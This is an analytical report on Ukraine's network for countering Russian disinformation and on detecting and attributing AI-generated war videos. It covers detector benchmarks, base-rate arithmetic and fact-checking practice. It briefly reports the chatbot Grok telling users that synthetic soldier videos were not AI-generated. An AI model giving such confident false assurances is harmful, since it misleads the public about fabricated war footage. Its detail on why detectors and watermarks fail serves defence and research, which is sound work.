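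The request also shows how the state judged the centre's performance. The CCD sent the Council 20 threat reports in 2022 and planned to send 60 in 2026. Another indicator, the share of its recommendations that government bodies carried out, was 100 percent in 2022, and the target is 100 percent for every later year. An indicator that stays at 100 percent can't be used to distinguish good years from bad ones, and none of the indicators measures response time or mistakes. The centre's head, Andriy Kovalenko, has also cited figures that describe activity, saying that it exchanges information with 65 institutions, including NATO, and has helped to block thousands of channels, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine.

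The CSC handles public communication. It began in the culture ministry, but its new statute, the State Committee for Television and Radio Broadcasting of Ukraine's *Статут Державної установи «Центр стратегічних комунікацій та інформаційної безпеки»* (2026), places it under that committee, which appoints its head, approves its staffing table and must agree its spending plan. Besides state funding, the CSC may accept foreign grants, donations and fees for its services. Its tasks include running campaigns in Ukraine and abroad, providing media-literacy training, developing a shared set of messages for the government and working with non-governmental organisations (NGOs). It must also promote the "One Voice" principle, under which state bodies are supposed to give consistent messages.

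The CSC's training reaches places where a ministry in Kyiv has little influence. Russian channels tailor stories to individual cities, telling people in Odesa, for instance, that Kyiv has plenty of the electricity they lack. The CSC runs three-day courses that teach civil servants in Odesa, Mykolaiv and Kherson, whom it calls "first responders", to recognise such stories and answer them in advance. It also works with a NATO centre on attribution, as its staff describe on StopFake.

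Security agencies and the broadcasting regulator have narrower roles. The SSU has closed bot farms, which are groups of fake accounts under common control. In 2022 the SSU, military intelligence and several ministries published a list of 100 Telegram channels linked to Russia and urged people to avoid them. The regulator, the National Council on Television and Radio Broadcasting, has recorded Russia's federal channels around the clock since February 2022 and sends its monitoring data to the CCD under an agreement signed that November.

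### The army

The StratCom department addresses the Ukrainian public and foreign audiences and conducts psychological operations against Russian forces. When Russian messages urged Ukrainians to surrender, it publicised the condition of prisoners returning from Russian captivity, whom one expert interviewed by Helmus and Holynska described as "tortured" and "exhausted". The military has also taught soldiers how to recognise disinformation and what not to post. The General Staff, which directs operations, issues the official figures on the fighting. Evgenia Genova, a journalist from Odesa, told Kalenský and Osadchuk that those figures helped keep people's spirits up.

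Control over publishing is looser at lower levels of the military. The Territorial Defence Forces reportedly have to clear their stories with the Ministry of Defence, but Helmus and Holynska cite a Swedish Defence Research Agency study that found wide freedom to publish at every level from brigade to squad. This freedom should help expose invented soldiers, because a brigade's own press officer can quickly find out whether a man who claims to serve in it exists, while an analyst in Kyiv would have to ask. It also means that real units post many unpolished clips from many accounts, and a fake soldier's video looks much like them.

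### Fact-checkers and analytics firms

StopFake and VoxCheck have rated posts for Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, since 2020. Meta labels the false ones and shows them to fewer people. Detector Media studies Russian propaganda and the quality of Ukrainian journalism, and makes a ten-minute radio programme for the occupied territories. Texty monitors roughly a thousand Russian websites and Telegram channels and publishes weekly trends, according to the Forum for Ukrainian Studies' *AI for freedom*. All four organisations answer to their own boards and donors, not to the CCD.

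LetsData, Osavul and Mantis Analytics use machine learning to look for coordinated campaigns in large volumes of online material. Some work directly for the government, including the National Security and Defense Council. LetsData's co-founder Ksenia Iliuk told Kalenský and Osadchuk that the company also tells clients when they should leave a story alone. Detector Media uses LetsData's tools to follow public debate in more than 30 countries, and the CSC has used the firm's material to write policy. The firms have a commercial interest in the threat, and they now supply organisations that are supposed to check one another.

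### The beehive and the mammoth

Liubov Tsybulska, a government consultant on hybrid threats, compared the Ukrainian network to bees who "know exactly where to fly and who to sting." Kalenský and Osadchuk used the image in their subtitle, *Beehive vs mammoth*. The beehive is Ukraine's collection of small groups, many of which do the same work, with no common headquarters. The mammoth is Russia's large, centralised propaganda apparatus. Taras Dzyuba of the Ukrainian armed forces told Kalenský and Osadchuk that Russian communicators follow a plan, need many approvals and don't adjust an operation even when they see the need.

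The report was a joint project of DFRLab and the European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats (Hybrid CoE), a Helsinki body that serves governments. It draws on 22 interviews totalling about 26 hours, about half of them held in Kyiv in May 2023 and the rest online in June. The interviewees came from the CCD, the CSC, the SSU, the armed forces, StopFake, Detector Media, Texty, LetsData and similar organisations. The report's ten lessons summarise themes that recurred in the transcripts.

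One lesson from Ukraine is that an overlapping, flexible division of labour works better than a rigid one. If several groups watch the same channels, one can catch what another misses, and the others can keep working if a power cut, cyberattack or forced move silences one of them. When groups using different methods reach the same conclusion, the public has more reason to believe it. A group that doesn't need a superior's approval can also publish sooner.

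Another lesson is that governments need civil society. The CSC's head, Ihor Solovei, said that NGOs are more flexible and reach audiences the government never would. Preparation matters too. In the summer of 2021, the foreign ministry wrote a plan that set out what each department would do in an invasion and how staff would communicate without mobile phones. Gosha Tykhyi, who advised the minister, thought the ministry would have descended into chaos without the plan.

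Suppose three groups check the same videos, and each independently misses one fake in five. All three will miss the same fake only once in 125 cases. But if each group also wrongly calls one genuine video in fifty a fake, and any of them may publish alone, the chance that at least one group denounces a given genuine video rises from 2 percent to almost 6. Overlap therefore reduces missed fakes but increases false accusations, which add to the liar's dividend. The reduction in missed fakes is also smaller if the groups tend to miss the same ones, which is likely when they monitor the same Telegram channels with software from the same companies.

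The report's method has a similar weakness. Nearly everyone interviewed was describing their own work, and the aim was to find practices that other countries could copy. The report deliberately leaves out how work was divided among institutions, partly because this was still developing and might not be the most inspiring part of the Ukrainian response. The research was therefore unlikely to show where that division of labour failed.

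Russia's centralized approach has also changed since the interviews, which predate Sora 2 by more than two years. ISW traces many of the AI-altered flag videos of 2026 to individual bloggers and units, who presumably need few approvals, so some Russian output is now decentralized.

### RAND's findings

Helmus and Holynska visited Kyiv in October 2023 and interviewed people in government, the military and civil society. They judged Ukraine's defence against Russian disinformation at home largely successful, though weaker in communities near the front. Its attempts to change minds inside Russia had mostly failed.

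The visitors found that the agencies worked together less well than Kalenský and Osadchuk had described. Both the CCD and the CSC identify Russian narratives and respond to them, but several interviewees said the two did not coordinate significantly. One said they "compete between themselves". Others described ministries as "islands" and "castles", each loyal to its own minister and political faction. One organisation's representative said that in a crisis, "We hit a wall." Interviewees rarely mentioned One Voice. Civil society also duplicated work. Several programmes monitored Telegram and posted their refutations on separate websites.

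Helmus and Holynska nevertheless concluded that the failure to coordinate had done less damage than one might expect. They recommended a loose, redundant network for answering disinformation in a future war, but would still coordinate major government campaigns. Kalenský and Osadchuk see duplication as a strength to encourage, while Helmus and Holynska see it as a drawback they accept for the sake of speed. On the RAND view, a government designing such a system from scratch should coordinate its ministries and leave the fact-checkers alone. Kalenský and Osadchuk's view gives it less reason to do either.

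The agreement between the two studies is weaker support than it looks because Helmus and Holynska cite the earlier report, interviewed a DFRLab representative, and spoke to several of the same organisations. Their evidence of success is mainly opinion polls and the judgement of practitioners. In 2023, for example, 95 percent of Ukrainians had confidence in their army. The share of adults whom Detector Media rated above average in media literacy rose from 55 percent in 2020 to 81 percent in 2022. Neither figure shows how much the network contributed, and Helmus and Holynska say that few programmes have documented their own impact. Iliuk offered a rival explanation: "The best debunk was a missile that each of us saw from our window". People who have seen a missile hit a block of flats need little help to disbelieve Russian claims about military targets.

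Kalenský and Osadchuk's interviewees contradicted one another. Some saw no successful Russian influence in Ukraine, while others described obvious successes. Some had noticed no prepared campaign around the invasion, but others had documented local Telegram channels that appeared in many cities and began spreading propaganda as if on command. Kalenský and Osadchuk took this as an argument for having many observers. That argument holds only if somebody compares their observations, and the interviews suggest that often nobody did.

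Later accounts are mixed. International Media Support's *Resilience of the Information Environment in Times of Crisis* is a 2026 guidebook by Ukrainian journalists, academics, NGO staff and officials. Its chapter on regulation acknowledges that the CCD and the CSC competed from the start but says officials later dealt with this. The chapter on NGOs, which relies on StopFake's experience and a survey of similar groups, still calls cooperation with the state unsystematic, especially against propaganda from AI-generated accounts. In the same chapter, Diana Dutsyk, who heads a media research institute, says much of the CCD's work is internal and not routinely published. This makes it hard for civil society groups to avoid duplicating that work.

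A 2025 law created a national system for responding to cyberattacks, with a lead agency, a central response team (CERT-UA), and sectoral and regional teams, according to *For four years, Ukraine has been effectively countering instruments of cyberoperations* (2026), a statement by Ukraine's parliament, the Verkhovna Rada. CERT-UA handled 5,927 incidents in 2025. The two information centres have no comparable law. One is based on a presidential decree and the other on a statute that the broadcasting committee approved, and their lines of command meet only near the top of the state.

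### What the end of US aid did

When the United States closed USAID in 2025, the NGOs lost money their budgets depended on. Nataliia Hanzha of Make Sense, a media NGO, says in the guidebook that her organisation had several backup plans and was already diversifying its income, but that nobody could have foreseen this loss. She says it lost part of its team and describes exhaustion across the sector. Other contributors report staff shortages and less donor interest in media literacy, and call for steady funding of independent monitoring.

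Some work survived. Internews Ukraine continued the annual survey of where Ukrainians get their news, which USAID had paid for. The survey shows monitors which channels matter, and its results remain comparable because the method stayed the same. StopFake and VoxCheck continued their daily fact-checking through the war. The guidebook gives managers' accounts but no total for the jobs or projects lost, so the size of the damage remains uncertain.

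The cuts exposed a flaw in the beehive argument. Many independent groups can survive a power cut in one office or a cyberattack on one website, because these affect one group at a time, but they can less easily survive losing a donor that many of them share. Kalenský and Osadchuk had noted that Ukrainian civil society relied on Western support, and the RAND researchers saw its organisations competing for limited funds. State money would make the monitors less dependent on foreign politics but dependent on a government that several of them publicly criticise.

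### The argument over censorship

In January 2020 the culture minister, Volodymyr Borodiansky, presented a 130-page draft law on disinformation. Its stated aims were to protect the information space, guarantee access to accurate and balanced information, and improve media literacy. Reporters Without Borders, in a statement on the website of bpb, Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education, called the draft ineffective and counterproductive. Bizcommunity reported that an association of regional publishers called it "a clear step towards censorship". DFRLab's *The pitfalls of Ukraine’s new concept bill on countering disinformation* (2020), an op-ed by an outside contributor, warned that the draft threatened the flow of genuine information.

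The critics objected to the remedy without denying that Russian disinformation was a serious problem. To punish false information, an official must decide what is false, and that official works for a state that journalists investigate. Parliament never passed the law. The idea came back in a later draft on "reliable information" that would have involved the national regulator. Council of Europe experts examined that draft against European standards on free expression.

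The president created the CCD by decree, without such a law. The Centre of United Actions (2021), a Ukrainian NGO, argued that the decree usurped powers that the constitution gives to the Cabinet. The complaint is more about who controls the CCD than what it publishes. But a body whose head the president can dismiss at will is badly placed to judge whether a damaging story about the president is a Russian fake.

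Ukraine had also banned Russian state television in 2014, the Russian social network VKontakte in 2017, and three channels linked to the pro-Kremlin politician Viktor Medvedchuk in 2021. All of Kalenský and Osadchuk's interviewees approved. Solovei defended the bans by arguing that such channels are "combatants" and not media. Helmus and Holynska mention experts who warned about the downsides of censorship, but also cite research showing that the VKontakte ban sharply reduced Ukrainians' activity there, even though they could have got round it with a virtual private network. That drop in activity doesn't show whether the ban changed what people believed, and many users moved to Telegram.

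On 24 February 2022 the government brought Ukraine's main national broadcasters together in a joint news programme, the United News telethon. The case for it was strong that week, when rumours were spreading that the country's leaders had fled and viewers needed one verified source. Critics object that a shared schedule arranged with the government leaves little room for criticism of the government and grows harder to justify as the emergency becomes routine. Kalenský and Osadchuk noted that by early 2024 some experts no longer saw a need for the format.

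The guidebook accepts wartime limits on broadcasting, including limits meant to produce a unified information policy, but calls for clear end dates. It warns that open-ended measures breed distrust and could later be used for political purposes. It also describes an order by the commander-in-chief that kept journalists out of some areas where there was no fighting. The army amended the order after protests. The chapter's contributors include a member of the broadcasting regulator and Yaroslav Yurchyshyn, who chairs parliament's free-speech committee, so the criticism comes partly from within the state. *Freedom of speech in 2026* (Yurchyshyn, 2026) also describes progress, such as a new law that opens parliamentary committees to the public.

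Some of the organisations that expose Russian fakes also criticise the government over press freedom. On 28 April 2026 parliament gave a first reading to a new Civil Code. The Institute of Mass Information's *The new civil code draft* (2026) lists 11 threats to journalism in it, including a right of reply for the subjects of a report even when the report is true. CEETV's *Ukrainian NGOs warn against threats to freedom of speech in new legislation* (2026) names Detector Media and Texty among the groups that asked parliament to revise the code. Stefanchuk, the speaker and a co-author of the code, had already rejected such criticism, saying the bill posed no risk to journalists, the Kyiv Independent reported.

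Russian media exploit these disputes. When parliament adopted a bill on content moderation, Russian television said that Ukraine had banned criticism of officials in online comments. StopFake replied that the bill only clarified existing duties. Such a reply carries more weight from an organisation outside the government than from the CCD.

Ukraine's bid to join the EU requires parliament to adopt new media legislation, including rules on labelling AI-generated content and on countering systematic disinformation without harming free expression. The member of parliament Yevheniia Kravchuk said the deadline is December 2026, according to the Verkhovna Rada.

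## Finding and verifying synthetic media

Monitoring and verification work as a series of filters. Analysts collect far more posts than anyone could read, group them by narrative, rank the groups, and examine only a few files closely. Mistakes carry over from one filter to the next, so an analyst who would have recognised a fake never sees it if nobody collected the clip.

### Collecting posts

The CCD's monitoring of EU accession shows that the first filter has to cover many platforms and a large volume of material. Between January 2025 and May 2026, its detection tool picked up 244,000 publications with a total of 1.39 billion views, an average of about 5,700 each. Suspect sources appeared on Telegram, VKontakte, X, Facebook, YouTube, TikTok, Threads and websites.

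EEAS and CCD counted 2,660 sources as suspect because of their behaviour, such as synchronised posting, coordinated reactions to news events and artificial amplification. A source can show these signs even if it publishes true stories, does not use AI and has no proven link to the Russian state. The total of 244,000 publications appears to cover the whole monitored conversation about accession and is not a count of fakes. The CCD did not publish how many of those publications came from suspect sources, or how close in time two accounts must post before it calls them synchronised.

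The same analysis also gives 2,680 suspect sources for a period ending a month earlier. The longer period should produce at least as many, so the two counts probably use slightly different data or definitions, and "about 2,660" is the safer figure to quote. The EEAS and CCD also call their data a selective sample that does not represent all Russian activity. The EEAS investigated around 80 incidents related to accession over the same 17 months, which gives some idea of how few cases are fully investigated.

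Platform companies limit what outsiders can collect. For *From Trust to Truth*, Solopova (2025) interviewed fact-checkers, AI developers and officials in Ukraine and Germany. According to the developers, Reddit had ended academic access, while Meta, TikTok and YouTube required long applications or charged high fees. Telegram was one of the few platforms that still allowed relatively unrestricted collection. That helps Ukrainian monitors, because a 2025 Ipsos survey found that 62 percent of Ukrainians use Telegram as a source of news. But Telegram's users do not represent everyone, and the best-known accounts posting clips of weeping soldiers were on TikTok. A monitor who mainly watches Telegram will probably see such a clip only after someone reposts it there.

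Detector Media told Solopova that it wanted tools that collect data from Telegram and Facebook together. Solopova proposes a European association that would give researchers, including those from non-EU countries such as Ukraine, supervised access to platform data under the EU's Digital Services Act.

### Sorting by narrative, reach and harm

Software can group posts that make the same claim in different words. One common method converts each text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, so that similar posts end up close together, and an analyst then names the groups. In the accession data the CCD found four:

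- The EU is prolonging the war to weaken Russia.
- Member states want to divide up Ukraine.
- European integration is a disguise for foreign control.
- Ukraine is incompatible with European values.

Grouping lets an analyst treat a new clip as the latest version of a known story. It also includes legitimate critics, since a Ukrainian who complains about corruption uses much of the same vocabulary as the fourth group. EEAS and CCD say that any response must distinguish criticism of reforms from coordinated manipulation. Analysts cannot do that from a post's topic alone, so they also need the behavioural signs.

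Ukraine's analytics firms scan millions of items a day, according to the Forum for Ukrainian Studies, which gives no accuracy figures. *Russo-Ukrainian war disinformation detection in suspicious Telegram channels* (Bazdyrev, 2024) offers some evidence on how well software sorts Telegram text. Its small public test used about 1,500 posts from 56 channels, which human annotators had rated as probably fine, doubtful or surely suspicious.

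The annotators worked from a list of tips. They gave calls for donations the lowest rating and photos of an attack the middle one, because most such photos were impossible to verify. The highest rating went to photos of an attack if the post mentioned Western weapons, which Russia was trying to discredit, and to videos of mobilisation in Ukraine. The labels therefore capture the kind of post that Russian channels tend to fake or exploit, and software trained on them would flag even a genuine video of a violent mobilisation.

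Bazdyrev scored the models by macro F1. For each of the three ratings, F1 combines the share of posts given that rating that deserve it with the share of posts deserving it that the model finds. Macro F1 averages the three scores equally, however rare a rating is. The best model, which was first trained on 250,000 other posts from the same channels, scored 0.62 on held-out posts from July 2023, when the training data was collected, but 0.47 on one set of posts from September. Always guessing the most common rating would have scored under 0.3 on both. Bazdyrev attributes the drop to changes in topics and vocabulary over those two months.

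When Bazdyrev merged the two suspicious ratings into one, the F1 score rose to 0.89, but that result comes only from July posts. Newer language models would probably do better, though someone would still need to decide what "suspicious" means. The best model is fast enough to be practical, since it could read about one post a second on an ordinary server, or 244,000 posts in under three days.

Analysts then rank what is left by reach and harm, both of which are hard to measure. Operators use fake accounts to inflate reach, so a ranking by views partly reflects how much effort they put into boosting a clip. DW told Solopova that bots and trolls can skew monitoring systems because the people behind them know the systems exist. Harm depends on what viewers would do if they believed the clip, so a fake order to surrender with 2,000 views among soldiers at the front deserves attention before a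 celebrity scandal with two million. Bazdyrev noted that even advanced detection systems did not estimate how dangerous a post was.

### Automated classifiers

Once a clip reaches the top of the list, the quickest check is a classifier. It is trained on many real and generated files and gives each new file a score, and the operator chooses the score that triggers an alarm. Some classifiers look for faint traces that generators leave in the pixels. Others track how frames change over time, and a newer type uses a language model that can process images to check whether the scene makes sense.

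Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real file. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

Deepfake detectors that score well in the laboratory can perform much worse on media in circulation. Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) built *Deepfake-Eval-2024* from 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possibly manipulated in 2024, many through TrueMedia.org, a free checking service for journalists. Compared with older test data, the AUC of open-source detectors fell by an average of 50 percent for video, 48 percent for audio and 45 percent for images. The best open-source video detector's AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.63.

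Commercial detectors did better, with the best reaching an accuracy of 78 percent on video, 82 percent on images and 89 percent on audio. The audio figure is probably too high, because the team used commercial detectors to help label some of the difficult recordings. Audio models retrained on the new material were about 7 percent less accurate for languages other than English, which matters for Ukrainian speech. The team also removed videos without realistic faces, so the results give little indication of how well detectors would work on footage of a distant soldier raising a flag.

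*Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025) describes simple classifiers, built on standard vision models, that perform nearly as well as the best commercial product on the same images. An agency may therefore gain more from training a detector on recent, relevant examples than from buying an expensive licence.

These tests predate Sora 2. Later tests focus on video that a model generates entirely or continues from a real picture, and the results are worse. In *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026), a general video classifier called VideoSwin averages an AUC of about 0.52 across 11 generators, and 0.48 on Sora.

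In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on material much closer to Ukraine's problem. They gave the first frames of 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other crises to nine generators, which produced 16,056 fake continuations. One of the nine was Seedance 2.0, from the family of models that ISW connects with Russian clips. Seven conventional detectors had AUCs between 0.68 and 0.99 on earlier tests, but on the new clips their average AUC ranged from 0.44 to 0.57, depending on the generator. When set to flag only 5 percent of real clips, the detectors found between 3 and 8 percent of the fakes.

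Liang and colleagues also tested how well general-purpose AI models could tell the real clips from the fakes. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with an average accuracy of about 63 percent when real and fake clips counted equally. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 labeled almost every clip real and caught fewer than 5 percent of the fakes. Both companies have since released newer models that this test doesn't cover.

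The specialised detector Skyra scored 69 percent accuracy, but this fell to about 55 percent when the researchers replaced the time labels on its frames with plain frame numbers and left the pictures unchanged. Skyra had apparently learned a quirk of how its training clips were labelled.

*Reality Perception Gap* (Liu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) is the newest test and the strictest about false alarms. It used 10,000 videos, including wartime footage, and 70 percent of them were fake or partly fake. All of them went through a simulation of reposting on six social networks. When 18 detectors were allowed to flag 1 percent of real videos as fake, none caught more than 15 percent of the fakes.

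Reposting weakens detection so much because platforms compress every uploaded video, which discards the fine detail that contains the traces of generation. The AUC of WaveRep, the best detector in the 1 percent test, fell from 0.93 to little better than chance after simulated reposting. D3's performance barely changed, because it uses motion rather than fine texture, but its AUC was only about 0.69 throughout. Detectors that reason about the scene missed more fakes when the subject was war, crime or disaster, probably because genuine footage of such events is also chaotic and of low quality.

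Neither team tested commercial detectors, and both simulated reposting instead of collecting clips that people had reposted. The products agencies buy may therefore do better. An agency can find out by testing them on clips from its own archive.

### Human inspection

People make similar mistakes when they have only the clip to judge by. Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 18 real and 18 generated clips to 87 untrained viewers, who were right 60 percent of the time. The viewers recognised 79 percent of videos animated from a still image as generated, but only 43 percent of those made from a text description. They also often mistook real nature footage for AI.

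*FakeParts* (2025) reports a more encouraging score of 75.3 percent for 80 participants, higher than any automated method in that test. Small local edits were among the hardest to notice, which is a bad sign for war footage because inserting one soldier into a video is such an edit.

| Study | Judges | Fakes recognised | Real clips called fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarfraz and colleagues | 87 untrained viewers | about 57% | 36% |
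| Liang and colleagues | 20 reviewers | 60.3% | 22.8% |
| Liu and colleagues | 212 students and 13 AI specialists | 44.5% | 33.1% |

The studies used different clips, so the rows are not a ranking of the judges. Liu and colleagues used only 22 clips, but the AI specialists they tested notably did no better than the students. Detection also depends heavily on which model made the fake. Reviewers in the test by Liang and colleagues recognised 75.8 percent of the fakes from one open-source model and 40.7 percent of those from Seedance 2.0.

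Fact-checkers look for visual errors. Myth Detector's *How Sora-Generated Videos Are Used to Discredit Ukrainian Soldiers* lists several from the wave of Pokrovsk videos in November 2025. Some surrendering soldiers had more than five fingers on a hand, and some background figures had merged. One soldier's glasses blended into his skin, and another cried red tears. In a clip of a soldier praying in a supermarket, all the products on the shelves were identical.

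Such an error is good evidence of a fake, but the absence of errors is weak evidence that the media is real, and it becomes weaker with each new generator. Compression can blur a face, so errors of anatomy or logic are stronger evidence of a fake than general smoothness.

### Context

Analysts can do much better than these viewers because they can look outside the file. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* labelled its material mainly in this way, by searching for the original with reverse image search or a quoted phrase, judging whether the source was trustworthy, and only then examining the file for signs of AI. A colleague who checked a sample of the video labels disagreed with 6.6 percent of them. Chandra and colleagues infer that human analysts are right at least 90 percent of the time. The true figure may be lower, because two analysts can agree and both be wrong, and because the study had already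 set aside files it could not classify.

For a clip of a Ukrainian soldier, four facts are worth checking: the unit, the place, the person's name and the original upload.

Uniforms often identify a soldier's unit, and missing or incorrect insignia can suggest that a clip is fake. *Sora Videos Of Ukrainian Soldiers Surrendering In Pokrovsk* (Malashenko, 2025), published by the fact-checking site Lead Stories, examined three clips in which most of the men wore no rank or unit emblems. One had a Ukrainian flag sewn on upside down below the elbow, although Ukrainian soldiers normally wear it on the upper arm. Myth Detector noticed that another soldier's name tag, which should have shown a surname in Cyrillic, contained only meaningless shapes. If a clip names a brigade, the brigade's press officer can look for the soldier. This check fails when the unit is cut off or retreating, which is also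 when rumours of surrender are most plausible. Soldiers don't always wear regulation uniform either, so a missing badge alone is not enough to judge a clip fake.

Geolocation is a weaker check than it used to be, because AI can insert a soldier into a scene of a real village. Analysts can check the soldier's name if the clip gives one, or search for the face if it doesn't. Fact-checkers traced one weeping soldier to a Russian streamer known as Kasha88. VoxUkraine has tried face-search tools but worries about their misuse.

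The original upload can settle a case immediately if it still exists. By 24 November 2025, the TikTok account Fantomoko, which had posted many of the weeping-soldier videos, was no longer available. A fully generated clip also has no older original for a reverse image search to find. An empty result is therefore consistent with either a fake or a genuine video filmed an hour ago.

Investigators can also check clips against news reports. Malashenko compared the clips with a DW feature on Pokrovsk from the previous day, which drew on interviews with soldiers and experts and did not mention a mass surrender, and with a Reuters dispatch in which Ukraine denied one. Such comparisons give stronger evidence against a claim about thousands of men than against a claim about one man.

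Analysts also have to check each file in a post separately. Myth Detector examined a post that combined AI videos with authentic photographs taken at other times, all presented as showing soldiers surrendering in Pokrovsk. Labelling the whole post "fake" would have been wrong about the photographs, and a reader who recognised one might then have doubted the label on the videos.

### Watermarks and provenance

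A watermark is a visible or hidden mark that a generator adds to its output. Watermarks and provenance records can both provide stronger evidence than a classifier, but mostly when they are present. A valid hidden mark from Sora, for example, is strong evidence that Sora made the clip. Investigators can conclude almost nothing from a missing mark, because the maker may have used another generator or removed the mark, or a platform may have stripped the data.

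The visible Sora logo has helped identify synthetic videos. Malashenko found it in all three Pokrovsk clips, though only after enlarging them and, in one case, reducing the contrast. In low-quality copies it can be too faint to see. Many viewers don't know what it means, and Myth Detector saw Facebook users accept clips as real even when the logo was plainly visible. Grok, the chatbot built into X, told users in several languages that the soldier videos were not AI-generated. Someone can also paste the logo onto a genuine recording to discredit it, so the logo alone doesn't prove that a video is synthetic.

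Liu and colleagues argue that detection from the file alone will eventually fail, because generated video that matches real video in every respect contains nothing to detect. They suggest building a signature into the generation process so that removing it ruins the picture. This would help identify media made with the tools of companies willing to adopt it, but not media from models that anyone can download and run, unless their developers built in a signature that users could not remove.

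### Why most alarms can be wrong

Suppose analysts have 10,000 clips, of which 200 (2 percent) are synthetic. A detector that catches 90 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of real clips will find 180 fakes, miss 20, and flag 490 real clips. Only 180 of the 670 alarms, or 27 percent, will be correct.

The detector is decent by current standards, but real clips outnumber fakes by 49 to 1, so most of the clips it flags are real. It flags 90 percent of fakes and 5 percent of real clips, so a flag multiplies the odds that a clip is fake by 18. The odds rise from 1:49 to 18:49, a probability of about 27 percent.

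The analysts now apply a second check with the same error rates to the 670 flagged clips. If its errors are independent of the first detector's, it flags 162 of the 180 fakes and only about 25 of the 490 real clips, so about 87 percent of the clips flagged twice are fake. However, the process now misses 38 fakes instead of 20.

Published results from the 2026 tests look worse than the example. The table applies them to the same 10,000 clips.

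| Check | Fakes found (of 200) | Real clips flagged (of 9,800) | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector in the example | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| Example with an independent second check | 162 | about 25 | 87% |
| WaveRep, set to 1% false alarms | 28 | 98 | 22% |
| D3, at its normal setting | 148 | about 4,300 | 3% |
| Reviewers in the study by Liang and colleagues | 121 | about 2,230 | 5% |

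The reviewers would probably do somewhat better in real work. They were looking at a collection of mostly fakes, which may have made them more suspicious than someone watching ordinary Telegram posts.

The jump to 87 percent requires the two detectors to make independent errors, which they rarely do when both examine the same pixels. Whatever misled the first detector about a real clip may well mislead the second. Liu and colleagues measured this with ordinary camera faults, such as a lens hunting for focus or grain in poor light. On real videos with these faults, D3's false alarm rate rose by 39 percentage points, and the rates of two other detectors rose by about 20 points each. Soldiers film on phones in bad light, so if one detector wrongly flags a frontline clip, the next is likely to do the same.

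If the second check wrongly confirms half of the 490 real clips as fake instead of 5 percent, it still confirms 162 fakes but also raises 245 false alarms, so only 40 percent of its alarms are right. If each added detector repeats every mistake of the first, that share stays at 27 percent no matter how many the agency adds.

A person looking at the same pixels is not fully independent of an automated detector either. Liang and colleagues selected 633 fake clips that five reviewers had all judged real. Gemini's success rate was 34 percent on these clips, compared with 50 percent on a comparable mix of fakes. Because the human and AI errors only partly overlapped, adding a human reviewer still helps, but less than multiplying their miss rates suggests.

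Checks are independent when they rely on different evidence. For example, whether a brigade has a soldier of that name does not depend on how a platform compressed the video. The order of the checks also matters, because an analyst who has already seen a score of "94 percent fake" will more easily find details suspicious. DW told Solopova that journalists should be able to verify material themselves before they consult an AI tool.

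The other way to improve the figures is to send the detector clips that are more likely to be fake. If sorting by narrative and behaviour raises the share of fakes among the 10,000 clips from 2 to 20 percent, the same detector gives 1,800 correct alarms and 400 false ones, so 82 percent of alarms are correct after a single check. But sorting by narrative could discard fakes that tell a new story.

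### How fact-checkers use the tools, and how they decide

Most of the fact-checking teams that Solopova interviewed focused on tools for spotting generated and manipulated material. They also used AI for transcription and subtitles, and most had looked into using ChatGPT to summarise long reports or find passages in them. Reverse image search was among their most common tools for checking files. The teams agreed, at a time when GPT-4o was OpenAI's current model, that human analysts recognised deepfakes better and faster than software did, and all of them expected detection to get harder. DW had spent at least three years helping to develop a deepfake detector called Digger but still could not fully build it into its routine.

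Accounts of Ukrainian practice differ. The Forum for Ukrainian Studies reports that VoxUkraine and Detector Media turned their long-running projects into classifiers that track falsehoods across languages and platforms. VoxUkraine's fact-checkers told Solopova that they had tried several times to define a task for AI using their own propaganda database, but found none they were ready to delegate. Both accounts may be true, because software can map old falsehoods well enough for research without being reliable enough to judge new ones. Solopova's interviews are better evidence of daily work because they come from the people doing it.

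VoxUkraine complained mainly that the tools missed fakes. They overlooked falsehoods that a person would easily catch and did much worse with screenshots and video. They handled easy cases, which take people little time anyway, but failed on the hard ones. Most of what they flagged was fake, whereas most alarms in the calculation above are false. The difference is probably because fact-checkers submit only clips they already doubt, and a large share of those are fake. An agency that ran the same tools over everything on Telegram would get a much higher share of false alarms.

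Solopova also asked 13 people how accurate a tool would need to be before they would use or offer it. Ukrainian fact-checkers said 70 percent on average and German ones 93 percent. But the one Ukrainian official asked for 95 percent and the one German official for 70. With so few respondents, the national differences may be due to chance.

Accuracy is a poor guide to buying a detection tool because it depends on how common fakes are. The detector in the example classifies 9,490 of the 10,000 clips correctly, or 95 percent. That satisfies the German fact-checkers, yet nearly three out of four of its alarms are wrong. Software that called every clip real would be 98 percent accurate but never find a fake. A buyer should ask how many fakes the tool catches at a fixed, low rate of false alarms, on compressed clips in Ukrainian and Russian.

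The tolerable error rate also depends on the task. Some of the German fact-checkers accepted about 80 percent accuracy for monitoring, where finding even part of the misleading content is useful. Before calling a recording manipulated, they wanted much higher accuracy and to see which frame or part of the image had led the software to its answer. A probability alone gives a journalist no evidence to show the public, and DW considered such results insufficient for a fact-check.

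A person therefore makes the final decision, which has at least three possible outcomes: real, fake and unknown. Chandra and colleagues could leave the unknown files out of their dataset, but a government centre has to keep them, record which checks it made and what evidence would change its assessment, and return to them if the original upload or the soldier turns up. CORRECTIV, a German investigative newsroom, normally has three people review a finding independently, and has not decided whether an AI tool could replace one of them or would have to be added as a fourth. It also thinks readers' trust in its process matters more than trust in any one conclusion, so when it makes a mistake, it explains what went wrong and corrects it.

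## Establishing who is behind a fake

An investigator who has proved that a video of a weeping soldier is synthetic must still answer four questions, each with its own evidence, to prove that Russia made it.

| Question | Evidence that can answer it | What may still be unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Is the file synthetic? | Visual errors, an older original, a check with the soldier's unit | The software |
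| Which tool made it? | A hidden watermark, a provenance record, the company's logs | The user |
| Who published it first? | Timestamps, archived posts, platform data | Whether the uploader made it, and for whom |
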